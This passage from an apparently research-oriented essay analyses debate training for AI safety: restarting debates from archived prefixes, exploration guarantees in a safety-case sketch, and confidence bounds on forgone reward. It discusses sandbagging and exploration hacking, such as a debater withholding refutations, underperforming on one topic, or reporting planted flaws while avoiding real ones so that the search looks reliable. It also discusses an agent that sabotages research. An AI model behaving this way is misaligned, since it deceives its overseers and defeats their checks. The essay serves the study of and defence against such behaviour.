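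(1 − λ)(0.6 − 0.2x) + λ(0.2 + 0.4x).

When λ is more than one-third, this average rises with x. Training Bob on a mix in which half the debates are restarts would therefore teach him to ask for more detail every time. His overall win rate would rise from 40% to 50%, but his win rate in ordinary debates would fall from 60% to 40%.

A large language model can make much finer distinctions than this, so the loss may be small or absent. In board games, Go-Exploit even improved value estimates on complete games. But the training reward alone can't rule out a loss, because it combines results from restarted and ordinary debates. The program would need to test Bob in full debates against a fixed set of saved opponents, and reduce the share of restarts if his results got worse.

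## Whether restarts can show that debaters explored enough

Testing Bob in full debates against saved opponents would show whether restarts had made him worse, but not how much better he could still become. A developer who wants to rely on debate training needs to know that too, and an archive of partial transcripts could supply some of the evidence.

### The exploration guarantee

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. They argue that debate training has brought the agent close to a global equilibrium of the game, and that near such an equilibrium the agent gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases. They also argue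 that continued training during deployment keeps that share small, and that so few errors can't add up to a disaster in this setting.

The first step needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't forgoing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. If π_A and π_B are the trained policies and r is Bob's expected reward, the reward he forgoes is

max_π r(π_A, π) − r(π_A, π_B).

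The developer has to show that this is small for both Bob and Alice. The maximum covers every policy Bob could follow, including policies unlike any tried in training.

Buhl and colleagues like this framing because the developer only has to estimate how much more reward the model could earn, without defining scheming or working out what the model intends. But they don't yet know how to obtain a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap in the sketch. They also note that a guarantee is worth much less if the reward is unreliable, since more exploration might then lead to worse answers.

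### What evidence the sketch proposes

Some suggested methods directly estimate how much reward a debater could still gain. A developer could train a separate model to predict the gain from further exploration. Or a trusted model could write n replies at some point in a debate, and the best of them would indicate the minimum that the debater should be able to achieve with more training. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open problems, suggests combining the two. Because best-of-n sampling takes a lot of compute, the predictor could learn from its results and then replace it. However, a trusted model may be weaker than the debater, in which case its failure to find a refutation is poor evidence that the debater couldn't find one.

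Another suggestion is to keep training Bob while Alice's policy stays fixed. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Such tests can expose weaknesses, as the adversary trained to beat KataGo showed. But Bob is usually a copy of Alice. If both avoid the same argument, Bob may never try it during further training, and Alice's reward will look as stable as it would at a real equilibrium.

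Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will also need new ways of looking inside the model. For example, analysing its internal workings might predict whether training levelled off because it reached an equilibrium or because exploration failed. Researchers could also deliberately build models that hold back, known as model organisms, and test which techniques force them to explore. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for a debate protocol that provably prevents the problem, perhaps by letting debaters extend solutions that are correct but could be better.

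### Measuring what further search still finds

An archive would allow a more direct measurement. Once training has levelled off, the developer freezes the debaters and takes a random sample of stored prefixes from which the next speaker normally loses. Each prefix then gets a much more thorough search than it had in training:

1. Sample 64 replies from the next speaker and finish each debate.
2. Take the most successful replies and give the opponent many attempts to answer them.
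3. Judge the replies that survive again, using fresh votes and judges that played no part in training.

Without the second step, a reply could win just because the opponent had only one chance to respond. The third step is necessary because the best of 64 noisy scores usually owes something to luck. The program should also keep these prefixes out of training, since the debaters will do better on positions they have practised.

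Suppose the search overturns the usual verdict at 6 of 300 prefixes, or 2%. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p that solves

Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(300, k) pᵏ(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

which is about 3.9%. The developer could then say, with 95% confidence, that this search would overturn at most 3.9% of the verdicts at prefixes like these in the archive. If the search had overturned none of the 300, the bound would be 1%.

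A longer search might overturn more verdicts. If Bob would write a particular refutation in 1% of his replies, a search of 64 replies has a 53% chance of missing it, and at 0.1% the chance rises to 94%. The developer can get some idea of what remains by checking how many verdicts a smaller search would have overturned, which takes no new replies. If 16 replies per prefix overturn two verdicts, 32 overturn four and 64 overturn six, then 128 would probably overturn more. If the count had already reached six at 16 replies, further search would look less worthwhile.

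When a restart overturns a verdict, the new verdict may still be wrong. A trick that fools all the judges counts as forgone reward, so it shows that training hasn't reached an equilibrium, but further training would teach Bob the trick. Problems with known answers would again help to distinguish tricks from valid corrections.

These measurements could also serve as training data for the predictor that Buhl and colleagues suggest, because each prefix provides a position and the amount gained by searching further from it.

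### Why the bound covers only stored prefixes

The 300 prefixes represent only the archive they came from. This is a serious limitation because a better policy might take Bob to positions that the archive doesn't contain. With Alice's policy fixed, the gain from replacing Bob's policy π with a new policy π′ is

Σₜ E[Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)],

where sₜ is the prefix at Bob's turn t and aₜ is his new reply. V is his usual expected reward from that prefix, and Q is his expected reward if he writes aₜ and then continues as usual. The average is over the prefixes that the new policy reaches, which the old policy may rarely or never visit.

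For example, Alice loses a root at step 7 when she divides by x − 2. Suppose Bob normally wins 10% of debates about her solution, but only 5% of those in which he attacks step 7, because he rarely finds the decisive follow-up. If he made both the attack and the follow-up, he would win 100%. A test that starts only from Alice's solution would have to find both turns at once. An archive that contains the attack can test the follow-up separately, which is its main advantage over testing new debates. But if the archive contains no attack on step 7, sampling 300,000 prefixes from it instead of 300 wouldn't help.

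If no reply at any possible prefix gained Bob more than δ, he couldn't gain more than δ times his number of turns by changing his whole policy. A random sample of stored prefixes can't show that this condition holds. It can put an upper bound on the share of stored prefixes where a reply would gain more than δ, but a new policy could steer the debate towards those prefixes.

The archive also isn't a fair sample of ordinary debates, because its selection rules favour some prefixes. A developer who wants a bound for ordinary debates would have to draw a second sample from new debates.

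### Rare refutations and avoided ones

Bob may fail to produce a refutation because he seldom comes up with it or because he avoids it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) defines exploration hacking as strategically altering exploration during training to influence the outcome. Under its formal definition, the model almost never produces the responses that training is supposed to reinforce, even though it can. Evidence of that ability could be success on a similar prompt or after a small change to the model's weights.

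A debater might be able to find the counterargument that exposes a flaw but leave it out, so the judge accepts a false conclusion. UK AISI notes that this could happen even if every policy that maximises the reward is safe.

Restarts help find refutations that are merely rare, but they do little to find one that Bob avoids. If he would write a refutation once in a million replies, 64 attempts have less than a 0.01% chance of producing it.

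If Bob avoids an argument, a restart can still test it, provided that the prefix already contains the argument and Bob then tries to win. For example, he might never start an attack on step 7 but continue one that is already in the transcript, because he still gains by winning. The prefix could come from a debate in which he made the argument by mistake, or another model or a person could write it. The restart doesn't help if Bob also avoids the decisive follow-up.

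Even after a successful restart, Bob may keep avoiding the attack itself, and restarting from Alice's solution wouldn't change that. Training him to imitate the supplied attack is more likely to work. Jang and colleagues found that examples written by another model could restore performance where reinforcement learning had not.

Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025) recommends training critics intensively on flaws that people have inserted or already know about. In debate, these include flaws in both the original answer and the other side's arguments. An archive could store such cases as prefixes with known refutations.

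The planted flaws could also help estimate how many real refutations the search misses. If the search found 60% of the planted refutations, six verdicts overturned by real ones would suggest that about ten could be overturned. This assumes that Bob finds and reports planted and real refutations equally often. A debater that recognised planted flaws could report all of them but avoid the real ones, which would make the search look more reliable than it was.

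People also can't plant a flaw that only a superhuman critic would notice. Redwood Research hopes that training might reach such flaws indirectly. Reinforcing a critique that the model had been avoiding might make it avoid fewer others, and training could then reinforce those too. The evidence for this cascade is limited. In Redwood's earlier experiments on models made to underperform, reinforcement learning restored performance reasonably efficiently, but not fast enough to suggest a rapid cascade.

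The paper also suggests having several different models explore and training all of them on the best attempts. A shared archive could do something similar by collecting prefixes from several models. An argument would then be missing from the archive only if every model avoided it or failed to think of it.

### Debaters that underperform on one topic

Brown, Kirch and colleagues published two experiments in 2026 on debaters that deliberately underperformed on one topic. In the first, they trained only the critic and varied how reliably the judge penalised it for accepting false claims on that topic. The critic recovered more slowly with weaker judges, even though correct criticism remained the best policy under all of them. Recovery was slow even with a perfect judge, and performance was still rising when training ended. The weaker judges imposed a smaller average penalty and were less consistent,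 so the experiment doesn't show which of these slowed recovery.

The second experiment trained both debaters through self-play. Longer debates slowed improvement on all topics, but especially on the one where the debaters were underperforming. Here the choice of judge made little difference. The debaters often gave away that they were underperforming, and the judges penalised them for it. They also agreed less often on that topic than on others, which counts against collusion as the explanation.

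Brown and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that improvement on the other topics failed to transfer to this one. Training on the other topics helped almost as much as training on this one directly when the debaters weren't trying to underperform, but very little of the improvement carried over when they were. The topic also improved slowly because it made up only a small part of the training data. When it made up half, it improved at the same rate as the others.

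This is a concern for any archive that relies on practice in one place to improve play elsewhere, because the back-generalisation that Setlur and colleagues found in mathematics could fail where a debater is holding back. The developer should therefore calculate the confidence bound separately for each topic. If one topic supplied 42 of the 300 test prefixes and all six overturned verdicts, its overturn rate would be 14%, with an upper bound of about 26%, even though the overall upper bound would be only 3.9%.

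A developer could also restart debates more often from archived transcripts on neglected topics. But Brown and colleagues don't consider changing the mix of topics a realistic countermeasure, because they knew exactly which topic was affected and a developer usually wouldn't.

In a companion post, Brown and colleagues describe five stages in removing an unwanted behaviour. Training has to present a situation that triggers the behaviour, and the model has to behave differently at least occasionally. The different behaviour has to change the reward, the reward has to change the model, and the change has to carry over to other situations. A restart can supply the situation, and a prefix written by someone else can supply part of the different behaviour. Neither helps if the judge fails to reward the better argument or if the improvement doesn't carry over.

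Of the countermeasures they list, the closest to a restart is writing the beginning of the model's private reasoning for it. They expect this to work best when the model acts on its reasoning and doesn't backtrack much. Supplying an attack on step 7 has a similar weakness, because Bob could drop the attack on his next turn.

It is unclear whether restarts would reduce the harm from longer debates. Restarting near the end leaves fewer turns before the verdict, which should help if recovery is slow because the reward comes late. But longer transcripts may also worsen transfer between topics, and a restarted debate keeps its long transcript. Brown and colleagues didn't test restarts or any realistic countermeasure, and they used small models on multiple-choice questions.

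Kenton and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they told Alice to give wrong answers, since training overcame the instructions even without a critic. But those instructions apparently covered every problem rather than a single topic, so recovery didn't depend on transfer from topics where the model was already trying to do well.
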